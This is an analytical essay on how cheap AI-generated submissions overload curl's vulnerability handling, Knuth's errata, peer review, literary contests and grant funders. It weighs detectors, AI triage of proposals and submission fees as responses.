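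A magazine editor can safely reject a good story, but curl cannot safely reject a true report of a vulnerability, because its users would remain exposed. Even a trivial report is hard to dismiss, because software projects give each confirmed vulnerability an entry in a public catalogue, known as a CVE, and if curl refuses to issue one, the person who reported the flaw can appeal and somebody else will. Stenberg explained this in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), where he announced that from 26 October people would have to report less serious vulnerabilities in public. Each report will take as much work as before, but the team hopes more people will share that work.

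The team had already closed vulnerability reporting for all of July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes almost immediate relief. Maintainers returned to new features and neglected documentation, there were no emergencies, and paying customers hardly noticed. Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited, and he expected a backlog with many duplicates when reporting reopened.

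In November the AI company Anthropic sent curl the results of an automated scan that the project had asked for, with 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers confirmed five (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Another 36 were ordinary bugs with no security risk, and three were not bugs at all. The change proposed in the last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. In total, 41 of the 45 findings were bugs that needed fixing, but most concerned unusual situations that no user had ever reported. A further 25 findings, all of low severity, arrived in early December, and the team put them aside because it was preparing a release that would announce 19 vulnerabilities (Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026).

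The bounty closed because of false reports, but the later restrictions were a response to accurate reports of mostly minor problems. A filter for fabricated reports would have helped in 2025 but would remove very little now.

### Donald Knuth's errors

Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report mistakes in his books for more than fifty years. The first person to find an error in certain books earns $2.56, paid through an imaginary bank, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #7* (2026). In a notice headed *Moratorium* (Knuth, 2026), he said he would not look at reports sent after 25 November 2026 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. He wrote that his available time is "now less than zero", and he insists on checking everything himself.

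According to Faisal's *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks* (2026), Knuth said in a lecture on 3 December that the reports had begun to pour in around May. Single emails listed 17 errors, then 91, then more than 200, and on some days he received as many as 300 reports. Even at two minutes each, 300 reports would take ten hours.

Knuth judged from a random sample that the vast majority of recent reports repeat errors someone else has already sent in. He does not complain that the reports are false. Duplicates become likely when many people give the same book to the same few AI models. Suppose a model can find 200 errors in a book, and 50 readers each run it and send in 100 of them. Knuth receives 5,000 reports, but at most 200 can be new, so at least 96% are repeats. None of the readers can know what the others sent, and none has done anything wrong.

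Waiting for an updated list should therefore help more than a pause alone, because readers can check their findings against it before writing to him. Public reporting at curl might reduce duplicates in the same way.

### How overload could bring in more entries

Bergstrom and Gross describe how a flood of papers could sustain itself. More submissions overload the reviewers, who then make more mistakes. This improves a weak paper's chances, because reviewers would accept it only by mistake. Authors who would otherwise have held back then submit their papers, which adds to the load.

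To see how large the effect might be, imagine a field that writes 1,000 papers a year, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its journal accepts every paper that reviewers score above 70. The score equals the paper's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the typical size of an error. A paper of quality q then gets in with probability

P = Φ((q − 70) / σ),

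where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, use nearly the same expression.

Suppose σ starts at 10 and authors submit when their chance of acceptance is better than 10%, the ratio of cost to prize in the entry condition. A paper of quality 57 needs a lucky error of 13 points, which happens about one time in ten, so the journal receives the 428 papers above roughly that quality. Then AI halves the cost of writing, and authors submit when their chance is better than 5%. The number of reviewers stays the same, and σ grows in proportion to their load.

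| Stage | Typical error (σ) | Lowest quality worth submitting | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10.0 | 57.2 | 428 |
| AI halves the cost | 10.0 | 53.6 | 464 |
| Reviewers become less accurate | 10.8 | 52.2 | 478 |
| More authors respond | 11.2 | 51.6 | 484 |
| Where it settles | 11.4 | 51.3 | 487 |

Reducing the effort of writing adds 36 papers directly, and the feedback adds another 23. The journal still accepts just under 300, but 43 of them have a true quality below 70, up from 35. Each round of the feedback is smaller than the last, so the process stops on its own.

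The growth may not stop if accuracy is more sensitive to load. Suppose σ grows with the square of the load. Submissions are again stable at 428 before AI, but once the cost halves, they rise to 464, then 494, then 519, and keep rising until authors submit all 1,000 papers. The journal could raise its bar to keep the number of acceptances constant, but with these numbers that would only slow the growth.

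The loop also depends on authors responding to small changes in their chances. Lawford cites a survey in which authors expected to be accepted far more often than they were. People that optimistic would submit whether or not reviewers were accurate, so they would hardly feed the loop. The loop also can't explain much of the growth at arXiv, where moderators do not choose a limited number of winners. Easier writing seems to be enough to explain the growth there.

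Bug reports can also multiply when the people who assess them make no mistakes. Stenberg reports that as soon as curl publishes vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers use AI to look for similar flaws elsewhere in the code and for gaps in the fixes. Each valid report the team resolves can therefore lead to several more. This should slow down as the flaws run out, and someone suggested to Stenberg that reports might level off within a few years. But curl's developers also introduce new flaws as they change the code, and its many options can combine in an almost unlimited number of odd ways.

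### Do busier reviewers make more mistakes?

The numbers in the journal example depend on how fast accuracy falls as reviewers get busier, and there is little evidence about this. Tang and colleagues describe the relation with the formula

σ′ = σ × w^β,

where w is the fraction of submissions that get a full review, σ is the typical error when all of them do, and σ′ is the error when fewer do. The exponent β measures how sensitive accuracy is to load. For most of their results they set it to 8, which means that reviewing 10% fewer papers would cut the typical error by 57%. That seems far too optimistic. They call the value illustrative themselves, and say that data from ICLR, another AI conference, suggest a lower one.

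Whether it makes sense to reject some papers at random also depends on the exponent β. Tang and colleagues study a lottery in which authors agree to a small chance of rejection before review, to reduce the reviewers' workload. Authors with weak papers lose little by entering, and in the model they enter if they care enough about the quality of what they read. At a β of 8, the reviews of the remaining papers improve enough to make up for the papers lost. At a β of 1, removing 10% of papers reduces the error by only 10%, and a lottery that everyone enters could easily discard more good work than it saves.

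NeurIPS has tested its reviewers by giving the same papers to two independent panels. In 2014, the panels disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers. If each had accepted a quarter at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%, so they did better than chance, but not by much. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, with five times as many submissions, the panels disagreed just as often.

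This is evidence against the idea that more submissions always mean worse reviews. It does not refute Bergstrom and Gross, whose argument concerns the load on each reviewer, because NeurIPS may have recruited reviewers as fast as it gained papers. Both experiments also took place before ChatGPT was released. The organisers could test the argument by randomly assigning some reviewers three papers and others six, then comparing how often each group agrees with a second panel.

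That would test only half of the loop. To find out whether authors respond to inaccurate reviews, researchers could study journals that suddenly gain many reviewers, for example because they start paying them. If Bergstrom and Gross are right, such a journal should soon receive fewer weak papers, even though AI still makes papers just as easy to write. If that ease is the whole explanation, the number of weak papers should stay the same.

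### Why the best editor might still fall behind

Achim finds a limit on what peer review can achieve even if reviewers never become less accurate and the editor follows the best possible policy. In his model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope (how broad and ambitious it is). Broad, ambitious projects are harder for weaker researchers to produce. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect their reviews to establish something valuable.

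The editor demands broad projects to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones. As an invented example, suppose a thorough review is worth 12 hours of work to an author, and each unit of scope takes a weak researcher 3 hours and a strong one 1. If the editor gives thorough reviews only to projects with a scope of 4, a weak researcher would have to work 12 hours to get one and would gain nothing, while a strong researcher would work only 4.

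If AI halves both costs, the editor has to demand a scope of 8 to keep the weak researchers out. Strong researchers still spend 4, so they are no worse off, but if each unit of scope takes an hour to check, every paper needs eight hours of review instead of four. With 400 hours available, reviewers can check 50 papers instead of 100. If costs fall to a tenth of their original level, they can check only 10. Broader papers may contain more, but Achim assumes a limit on the value that reviewing one paper can establish, so greater breadth cannot indefinitely make up for reviewing fewer papers.

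The editor can also make imitation less attractive by treating strong and weak papers more alike. In Achim's model, strong papers then get less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers get more. Each hour of reviewing establishes less value on average, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours, which worsens the shortage. Once papers are easy enough to produce, verified knowledge, the total value that peer review establishes, stops growing and may fall. It can level off if the editor treats strong and weak researchers the same, but under some conditions it keeps declining.

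Achim does not conclude that everyone loses, because the effort researchers save might outweigh the lost knowledge. He assumes that researchers benefit from the scientific value a review establishes and so want their work checked thoroughly, but someone who mainly wants another line on a CV would prefer a quick and lenient review. The model therefore seems better suited to leading journals, where authors want the endorsement of demanding reviewers, than to journals that accept most submissions.

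The result reverses if the editor can observe quality directly. The editor then does not need ever broader projects as proof of quality, and easier production never reduces verified knowledge or reviewers' time, and may increase both. Better preliminary checks would help for the same reason, even if they revealed quality only partly.

curl comes closer to this case than most journals do. A reproducer lets a maintainer see that a fault is real, and the project has confirmed many more vulnerabilities than before. But it does not show whether the fault matters to anyone, and the maintainers still have to work that out by hand. Their supply of time has not grown in the way the reversed result allows, either, since they took a month off and have considered leaving Anthropic's programme if it keeps producing trivial findings.

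The evidence from journals fits parts of Achim's argument. Kusumegi and colleagues found a change in what polished writing indicates, as one would expect if weaker authors can now imitate stronger ones, but their finding concerns prose rather than scope. Reviewers' growing reluctance to accept invitations also fits, but it began years before AI could have caused it.

To test this properly, researchers could record each paper's scope at submission, such as its number of experiments and datasets, and check after publication how often independent teams reproduce its results. If Achim is right, scope should have become a poorer guide to which results hold up since AI made broad papers easier to produce, and the number of results that hold up should have grown more slowly than the number of papers. Both effects should be smallest in fields where a reviewer can check the main claim within minutes,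 for example by running a program, and largest where checking it requires a new experiment.

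## Can organisers detect generated entries or let AI do the first reading?

Achim's model gives selectors a reason to want a low-effort preliminary check, even one that reveals quality only partly. Software offers two such checks. Detectors help organisers who forbid generated entries or expect them to be poor. In machine triage, an AI system decides which entries get a full reading, so it has to judge quality directly.

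### How well do detectors work?

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, which are models trained on large numbers of human and generated texts to tell them apart by style. Pangram, for example, divides a text into segments, gives each one a probability of being generated and then labels the whole text (*AI use in American newapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 2025). Other detectors, such as the free program Binoculars, measure how predictable the text is to a language model, because chatbots tend to choose likelier words than people do. Both methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how extreme it must be to flag a text. Requiring a more extreme score wrongly flags fewer people but misses more generated text.

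Detectors differ a good deal in quality. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven and ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second. Originality.ai caught a larger share of generated text but also flagged more human text.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, on 36,427 documents that included essays, fiction, news and peer reviews. Pangram's latest version caught 97% of the fully generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people. With no errors in that many texts, the true rate of false positives on similar writing is probably below 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon did about as well, with one false positive, when the team asked it who had written each text. In May,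 people mocked *Granta* for asking the chatbot Claude whether AI had written a disputed prize story. Desai and colleagues conclude that this method would have worked a few months later.

Results outside such collections are less clear. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 105 web articles from sites with a reputation for publishing AI filler. Each detector missed about 30%, assuming AI wrote all 105, which nobody could confirm.

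*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real selection process. The researchers ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost nobody in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have used ChatGPT, but by 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Earlier research had found that detectors wrongly flagged non-native writers more often, but Isley and colleagues found no higher rate of false positives among international applicants or those who had to take an English test.

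The programme's staff did much worse than the software. Five admissions officers each read up to 100 essays, half of them probably generated, and rated how likely it was that AI had written each one. They would have rated a generated essay as more suspicious than a human-written one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Polished and disguised text

These tests mostly compare human-written text with machine-written text, but many entrants submit something in between. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 306 research paper abstracts from 2013–15, before chatbots could have written or edited them. They had a Google model either polish each abstract or write a new one from the paper, then ran the results through a humaniser, a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

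| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original human abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Human abstract polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84% |
| AI-polished or AI-written abstract after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

Someone who does the research, writes it up and asks a chatbot to improve the English is therefore far more likely to get caught than someone who generates the whole text and disguises it. The polishing instructions went beyond correcting grammar and asked for better prose that sounded more human, which a contest might reasonably forbid. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humaniser preserved the meaning, and a reader would soon notice a garbled abstract. They also used an older version of Pangram. The current version is meant to ignore light editing, so it may flag polished text less often.

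Non-native writers have the most to gain from polishing. At the programme that Isley and colleagues studied, 69% of international applicants had at least one flagged essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic ones. Rejecting flagged entries would therefore exclude a larger share of international applicants, even if the detector made no more mistakes about them. The problem may be worse in other languages. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Originality.ai wrongly flagged as AI-generated 88% of the articles that two smaller AI models had polished.

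Detectors may eventually be able to judge separately whether a text's wording and its ideas came from AI. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge both in a sample of 860 documents. When AI had written or polished the prose but a person had supplied the ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. When people had written up AI's ideas in their own words, it correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time. Five other leading models scored between 30% and 80%. Separate judgements would be more useful than a single score to an organiser who cares about ideas and doesn't mind help with the English, but the approach needs testing on people who are trying to hide how they used AI.

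### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of generated entries and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If a call receives G generated entries and H human ones, the share of flagged entries that are innocent is

(0.01 × H) / (0.01 × H + 0.9 × G).

By the day *Clarkesworld* closed submissions, it had received 500 generated stories and 700 human ones that month. The detector would have flagged 450 of the generated stories and seven of the human ones, so about 1.5% of the flagged stories would have been written by humans. In a contest with 1,000 entries, of which 20 are generated, the same detector would flag 18 of those and about ten of the 980 human entries, so about 35% of the flagged entries would be written by humans. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but accusations based on its flags would be wrong far more often in the second because so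 few of the entries are generated.

A detector's flag is stronger evidence if an organiser has some other reason for suspicion, such as five stories from one person in a day, because a larger share of such entries will be generated. Running a detector on every entry just in case gives the weakest evidence against each person it flags.

Desai and colleagues report much better figures for Pangram than 90% and 1%. In the quiet contest, a detector that caught 97% of generated entries and wrongly flagged 0.03% of human ones would identify 19 of the 20 generated entries and probably accuse nobody falsely. If those rates hold up in practice, false positives on purely human text are no longer the main problem.

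Polished text is then the main problem. Suppose 100 of the 980 human entrants had a chatbot polish their work, and the rules allow it. At the rate Karr and colleagues found, the detector would flag 64 of them along with 19 of the 20 generated entries, so about three-quarters of the people it flags would have broken no rule. If the 20 cheats use a humaniser, the detector will probably catch none of them, and nearly everyone it flags will be an entrant who used a chatbot only for polishing.

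### What should count as proof?

A flag justifies a closer look, as in Clarke's second queue, but not a public accusation. Running a second detector helps a little. *AI use in American newspapers* compared two detectors on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 392 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 490 of the 500 it had labelled as human. Requiring both detectors to flag an article would have led to about a fifth fewer accusations than using Pangram alone, though some of the authors cleared may have used AI.

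Repeated flags against the same person are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a detector that wrongly flags 1% of texts made its errors at random, an honest writer who entered 20 contests would have an 18% chance of at least one flag and almost no chance of five. But detectors respond to style, and people keep their style from one story to the next, so the same few honest writers could be flagged repeatedly. This matters when organisers ban people or pass their names to other editors.

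Chatbots can explain their verdicts and quote the passages they relied on, which at least gives an accused writer something to answer. But an explanation can sound reasonable and still be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots existed, though anyone can put an old date in a generated essay. When it used this argument on texts that combined a person's ideas with AI-written prose, its accuracy at judging who wrote the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

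Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and disclosed AI use, and asking authors to explain their work. Drafts and timestamps helped clear the writers in two of this year's disputed literary prizes. Organisers can ask photographers for the original camera file and illustrators for the layered file. Checking this material takes far longer than running a detector, so it makes sense only for finalists. Organisers should announce the requirement before the call opens, so entrants know to keep their drafts.

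The evidence required should depend on the penalty. When an editor rejects a story on suspicion, the author loses one chance but can send the story elsewhere. The British funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) can impose much heavier penalties. Under its *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, someone found to have committed misconduct with generative AI may lose the application, be removed from a funded project and be banned indefinitely from applying. Before imposing a penalty like that, an organiser should show the applicant the evidence and allow an appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

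Many organisers simply ask entrants to declare that they did not use AI. In 2023, the master's programme added this to the declaration that every applicant had to sign. More than half of the 2025 applicants apparently signed it but submitted a generated essay. The programme did not run any detection software, so applicants faced little risk of formal punishment.

A rule that allows AI but requires people to disclose it would probably penalise those who are honest. After adjusting for writing quality, Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed were generated. They estimate that each generated essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for a typical AI user, though unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of this. Those officers were only guessing, so applicants who admitted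 using AI would probably face a larger penalty, while those who lied might avoid it. Disclosure seems more likely to work where the selector has promised not to hold AI use against anyone and has a believable reason to want the information.

The simplest alternative is to allow AI and hold entrants responsible for what they submit. This ends disputes over authorship but does not reduce the number of entries selectors have to read.

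### CRANE rejects half its bids by machine

CRANE, a British network for cybersecurity research, took this approach and also used AI to read the proposals. The University of Oxford leads the network with £6 million from UKRI's engineering council, according to Greenberg in *UKRI Launches Cybersecurity Network to Improve UK Resiliency*. In June 2026, CRANE (2026) invited its members to propose pilot projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to award in grants of up to £50,000, and proposals for the largest grants could run to 4,000 words.

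The network had already taken steps to limit its workload. Each member could lead only one proposal and take part in two, and had to send a short expression of interest first. The call closed on 31 July, and CRANE planned to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks for reviewers to read the proposals and a panel to rank them.

In its call document, CRANE allowed applicants to use AI to write their proposals. It also warned them that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but said reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and the panel would make the final ranking decisions.

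On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half the proposals before any human had read them. Academics were dismayed, and UKRI drew some of the criticism because it had told researchers that same month that it was committed to "maintaining the centrality of human judgement", as Salmon (2026) notes in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*. Within two weeks, CRANE promised to review every application again, including those that had passed the first time, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

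Most applicants would have taken the document to mean that AI might help a reviewer, although CRANE could argue that it had given notice, since rejecting a bid at the first stage is a form of initial assessment. The promise that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews means little for a bid that had no reviewer. Using this process on cybersecurity researchers was also awkward, because the call listed ways to "avoid automation bias and maintain meaningful human control" among its suggested topics.

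CRANE seems right to review every bid again, rather than only the rejected half. The budget is fixed, so any proposal it reinstates may displace one that had passed, and the panel can't compare the two fairly unless both have had the same kind of review. This also means that CRANE will do all the reading it tried to avoid, with projects due to start between October and December.

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa", which funds biomedical research with grants of up to €1 million, has used AI triage for longer. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes the pilot that came first. In one round, the system flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed. Two people checked each flagged application and put 46 back into consideration, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*. The foundation rejected the other 76, and specialists reviewed the remaining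 638.

The human readers therefore overruled the system on 46 of the 122 bids it marked for rejection (38%), even though these were only the sixth of the pool that it rated weakest. Rejecting half, as CRANE did, also removes entries rated much higher. Nobody has reported whether any of the 46 went on to win a grant, so the readers may have been too generous. Checking the rejections also uses up much of the benefit. The system reduced the specialists' workload by only 11%, and that required two people to look at the 122 bids.

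The European Research Council forbids reviewers to let an AI system assess a proposal, or to use an AI summary to avoid reading it in full (*The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, 2026). The ban applies even if the system runs on the reviewer's own computer and nothing leaks.

### How good is a machine's first reading?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* compared AI scores with human ones for 2,267 proposals that UKRI received in 2023. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, performed best of the six models tested. It can run offline, which kept the proposals confidential. The researchers averaged ten scores for each proposal, changing the instructions slightly each time.

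| Correlation with | AI | Another person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| An individual reviewer's score | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| An individual panel member's score | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The AI did slightly worse than an additional reviewer and much worse than an additional panel member. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably helps them agree. The AI also saw only two sections of each proposal and nothing about the team, and it was far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström, 2026) found a similar average correlation of 0.22 between AI and expert scores in an earlier test on Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994.

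Suppose that a funder rejects the half of its proposals with the lowest AI scores, and that the reviewers' average score is the right answer. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with that average. If the scores follow bell curves, the funder would reject about 32% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in the top tenth, compared with 50% in a lottery. If one human reviewer made the cut alone and three others then judged the result, the loss would be about 26%. On these figures, the model would do a poor job of choosing which half to reject, and a single human reviewer wouldn't do much better.

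Stanford Impact Labs, which funds social research, got better results with a more elaborate system. It receives more than 70 short proposals a year, and generalist reviewers choose about 15 for experts to examine. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system of AI agents that researched the background to each proposal and then compared the proposals in pairs, more than a thousand times. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with $3,000 for the human reviewers, or roughly $3 a proposal instead of $43.

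In a test on more than 200 past applications, the AI identified the projects that eventually won funding about as well as the generalists had. The test favoured the generalists in one respect, because a project could win funding only if it had first got through the human process. But the AI may have had an advantage if its background research turned up later work by the winners. Stanford Impact Labs found that the AI would have shortlisted somewhat different projects, possibly favouring certain fields or methods. The organisation lets applicants opt out, and a person still reviews every proposal.

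### Which chatbot wrote the letter?

When organisers and applicants both use AI, an applicant's score may depend on which chatbot they chose. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, matching each of ten real job adverts with 50 real CVs. Eleven AI models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. Nine of the models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone or both, producing 414,000 evaluations including repeats.

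Candidates' scores depended partly on which model had written their letter. When evaluators saw only the letter, a candidate scored 0.45 points above their own average with one from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.53 below it with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model that runs on a laptop. That difference of about one point is large, given that the CVs of strong and moderate candidates differed by only 2.25 points on average. When evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured their own letters, by up to 0.22 points, although Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference.

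To test whether this could change who gets an interview, Pagan and colleagues gave letters from one model to the 25 candidates with the strongest CVs for each job, and letters from another model to the 25 weaker candidates. When everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their places. In the worst combination, with Llama writing for the strong candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, an extra 1.8 lost theirs. This modest effect would probably be larger for an employer whose system reads only the letters, because the evaluators in this test could also see the CVs.

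The evaluators favoured similarity to the job advert above any other quality in a letter. Human employers on Freelancer.com paid extra for this kind of tailoring until chatbots made it easy, and then largely stopped. An employer who uses AI for the first reading may bring back a preference that experienced human employers had good reason to drop.

All the letters in this experiment came from AI, so it doesn't show what happens to people who write their own. Pagan and colleagues cite another experiment, by Xu and colleagues, in which AI evaluators chose CVs they had generated over equivalent human-written ones 67–82% of the time. Human admissions officers marked down essays they thought were generated. So applicants who don't know whether a person or a program will read their application can't tell whether using a chatbot will help or hurt.

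Anonymous contests face a further risk, because removing names no longer guarantees that newcomers compete on equal terms if an AI reader can recognise established authors from their prose. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and of none of 91 stories by writers it did not know, but nobody has tested whether recognition changes the scores.

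### Why an organiser might still use one

The fair comparison for AI scoring is the reading that entries would otherwise get. Petr Knoth, who leads a UKRI-funded project on AI in grant review, says reviewers' fatigue often makes results resemble a lottery (Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*). Human reviewers of the UKRI proposals agreed with each other only weakly, and that was in 2023, before most of the recent growth in applications. If a funder has time to read only half its bids, an AI score that loses a third of the best ones is better than a random draw that loses half. People rejected by a machine may feel worse treated than people who lose a draw, but any with good proposals had a better chance with the machine.

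AI review is also the only kind that can expand as fast as the number of entries. If applications to Stanford Impact Labs doubled, the AI ranking might cost about $200 more, while the human ranking would cost another $3,000 and take twice as many hours from qualified people, which are harder to find than the money.

However, applicants can use the same models. Anyone who knows or guesses which model screens entries can run drafts through it until one scores highly, and *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* warns that people may start writing for AI instead of for experts. Scores that predict quality today could become less informative once applicants adapt, as tailored letters did.

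An organiser can avoid some of these problems by using the score to decide what people read first, without rejecting anything automatically. A person can then start with the most promising entries and check the low-scoring ones more quickly. If there are too many entries even for that, the organiser can still estimate how many of the machine's rejections deserved a full reading. Suppose the machine rejects 500 entries and a person reads 50 of them, chosen at random. If none of the 50 deserved a full reading, then probably no more than 6% of the 500 did, or about 30 entries. If five did, there are probably about 50 in total, and the organiser can move the cut-off before sending any rejections.

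## Do fees and caps keep the numbers down without shutting out good entrants?

Detectors and AI readers deal with entries that have already arrived. Organisers can also discourage people from sending so many, by charging a fee for each entry or capping the number each person may submit. Neither measure requires anyone to work out who wrote an entry. Entrants decide which of their entries are worth the fee or one of their permitted attempts.

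### What a fee does to the calculation

With a fee f, an entrant's average winnings, p × v, have to cover the fee as well as the cost c of making the entry:

p × v > c + f.

AI has pushed c towards zero, but it cannot lower f, because the organiser sets it.

On average, a 5,000-word submission to *Clarkesworld* earns about $2.50 to $3.40, while a generated one might earn a few cents. A $1 fee would make generated stories unprofitable and still leave the average writer slightly ahead, but a $3 fee would wipe out most or all of that writer's gain. The organiser therefore has a range of only a couple of dollars in which to set the fee, and even that assumes spammers know their odds. Someone who believes a video claiming that one in ten generated stories will sell expects $70 from each, and will pay $3 a story until enough rejections arrive to change their mind.

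Most people don't write short stories for the income, so many would pay $3 anyway. But $3 means much more to some writers than to others, and Clarke decided against a fee for fear of losing too many legitimate authors. A flat fee favours writers with money. It is not a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a weak writer can pay it as easily as a strong one.

A fee can also help when it deters nobody, because it can pay for more readers. If readers earn $15 an hour, a $2.50 fee would pay for ten minutes' reading of each additional entry. This works only if organisers can find more readers to hire.

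### Refunds and deposits

It also matters when the entrant pays, and whether the organiser ever gives the money back. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, a study of economics journals, compares several arrangements. To see how they differ, take a fee of $100 and two authors. The weaker one expects a 90% chance of desk rejection and a 1% chance of acceptance, and the stronger one expects 20% and 30%. On average, the fee then costs them:

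| Arrangement | Weaker author | Stronger author |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays, no refunds | $100 | $100 |
| Refund after a desk rejection | $10 | $80 |
| Refund unless the editor desk-rejects | $90 | $20 |
| Payment only on acceptance | $1 | $30 |

Refunding the fee after a desk rejection gives the biggest discount to entrants who expect to fail early. A fee due only on acceptance hardly deters anyone. It reduces the value of winning, but an entry that takes no money or effort to make is still worth sending, however small its chance.

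A deposit that the organiser keeps only after a desk rejection comes closest to a costly signal, since weaker authors expect to lose more. Overconfidence would weaken this effect, because authors who greatly overestimate their chances will expect to get the money back. The deposit also gives the organiser a financial reason to reject submissions. As Fourie notes, a refund next year does not help an author who lacks the cash today. A fee that authors owe later, whatever the outcome, would help those short of cash and deter weak entries just as well, if the organiser could collect it.

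### Paying with time, effort or electricity

A journal that takes a year to answer is already charging a price in waiting time. Fourie works out how large a fee a journal would need on top of the wait to keep submissions within what its reviewers can handle. In the simplest version of his model,

fee = (1 − z − h) × prize,

or nothing if the result is negative. The prize is the extra value of publishing there instead of in the next journal down the ranking, adjusted for the wait. The number of reviews the journal can get, as a share of those it would need if every possible author submitted, is z. The share of the prize that waiting already costs the author is h. The formula assumes that authors' own estimates of their chances lie evenly between 0 and 1.

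If the journal can review 40% of the possible papers, and the wait deters authors as much as a fee of 25% of the prize would, the actual fee has to be 35% of the prize. If it can review 75%, the wait alone deters the rest. A journal that speeds up its decisions, perhaps with AI, would therefore need a higher fee.

Slow review is probably a poor defence against mass production, because an author with forty papers can submit each to a different journal and keep writing, while an author with only one loses a year waiting for a decision.

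An organiser can also demand more effort from entrants, but longer or more ambitious entries take longer to assess, which exhausts the reviewers in Achim's model. The ideal requirement would take an entrant hours to meet, even with AI, and a selector seconds to check.

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar defence against junk email. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to spend some seconds solving a puzzle, and the recipient's computer could check the answer instantly. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but at ten seconds a message, one computer could send only 8,640 messages a day, too few for a spammer. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that the plan would fail, because spammers controlled so many hijacked computers that any puzzle hard enough to stop them would also obstruct legitimate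 senders.

Puzzles suit open calls even less well than they suit email, because a spammer needs to send millions of emails, while a few hundred extra stories can swamp a magazine. If a rented processor costs about four cents an hour, a puzzle would have to run for roughly a day to add $1 to the cost of an entry. A writer with an old laptop would also wait longer than someone who rents fast machines.

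### What journals charge, and where the papers go

Submission fees were common at leading economics journals long before chatbots. Fourie found that 113 of the 500 highest-ranked journals that accept unsolicited papers charged a fee in July 2026, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. For most of the journals he counts as free, he relied on an automated search that found no charge, but a check against a second search suggested few errors.

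He could compare 66 of the journals with a list from 2019. Since then, 23 had raised their fee and one had lowered it. Some of these rises, such as the *European Economic Review*'s from €100 to €125, may be little more than inflation. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, only one of the 29 journals that were free to everyone in 2019 had introduced a fee. Most journals have evidently responded to the growth in submissions in some other way, or not at all.

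Two organisers turned to fees in 2026. According to Lawford, *California Management Review* introduced them on 1 September, citing a sharp increase in manuscripts and saying its existing caps had not been enough. Zhong (2026) reports in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that IJCAI-ECAI 2026, a large AI conference, charged $100 for each paper after the first. Under that rule, a student who submits one paper pays nothing, while someone who submits forty pays $3,900.

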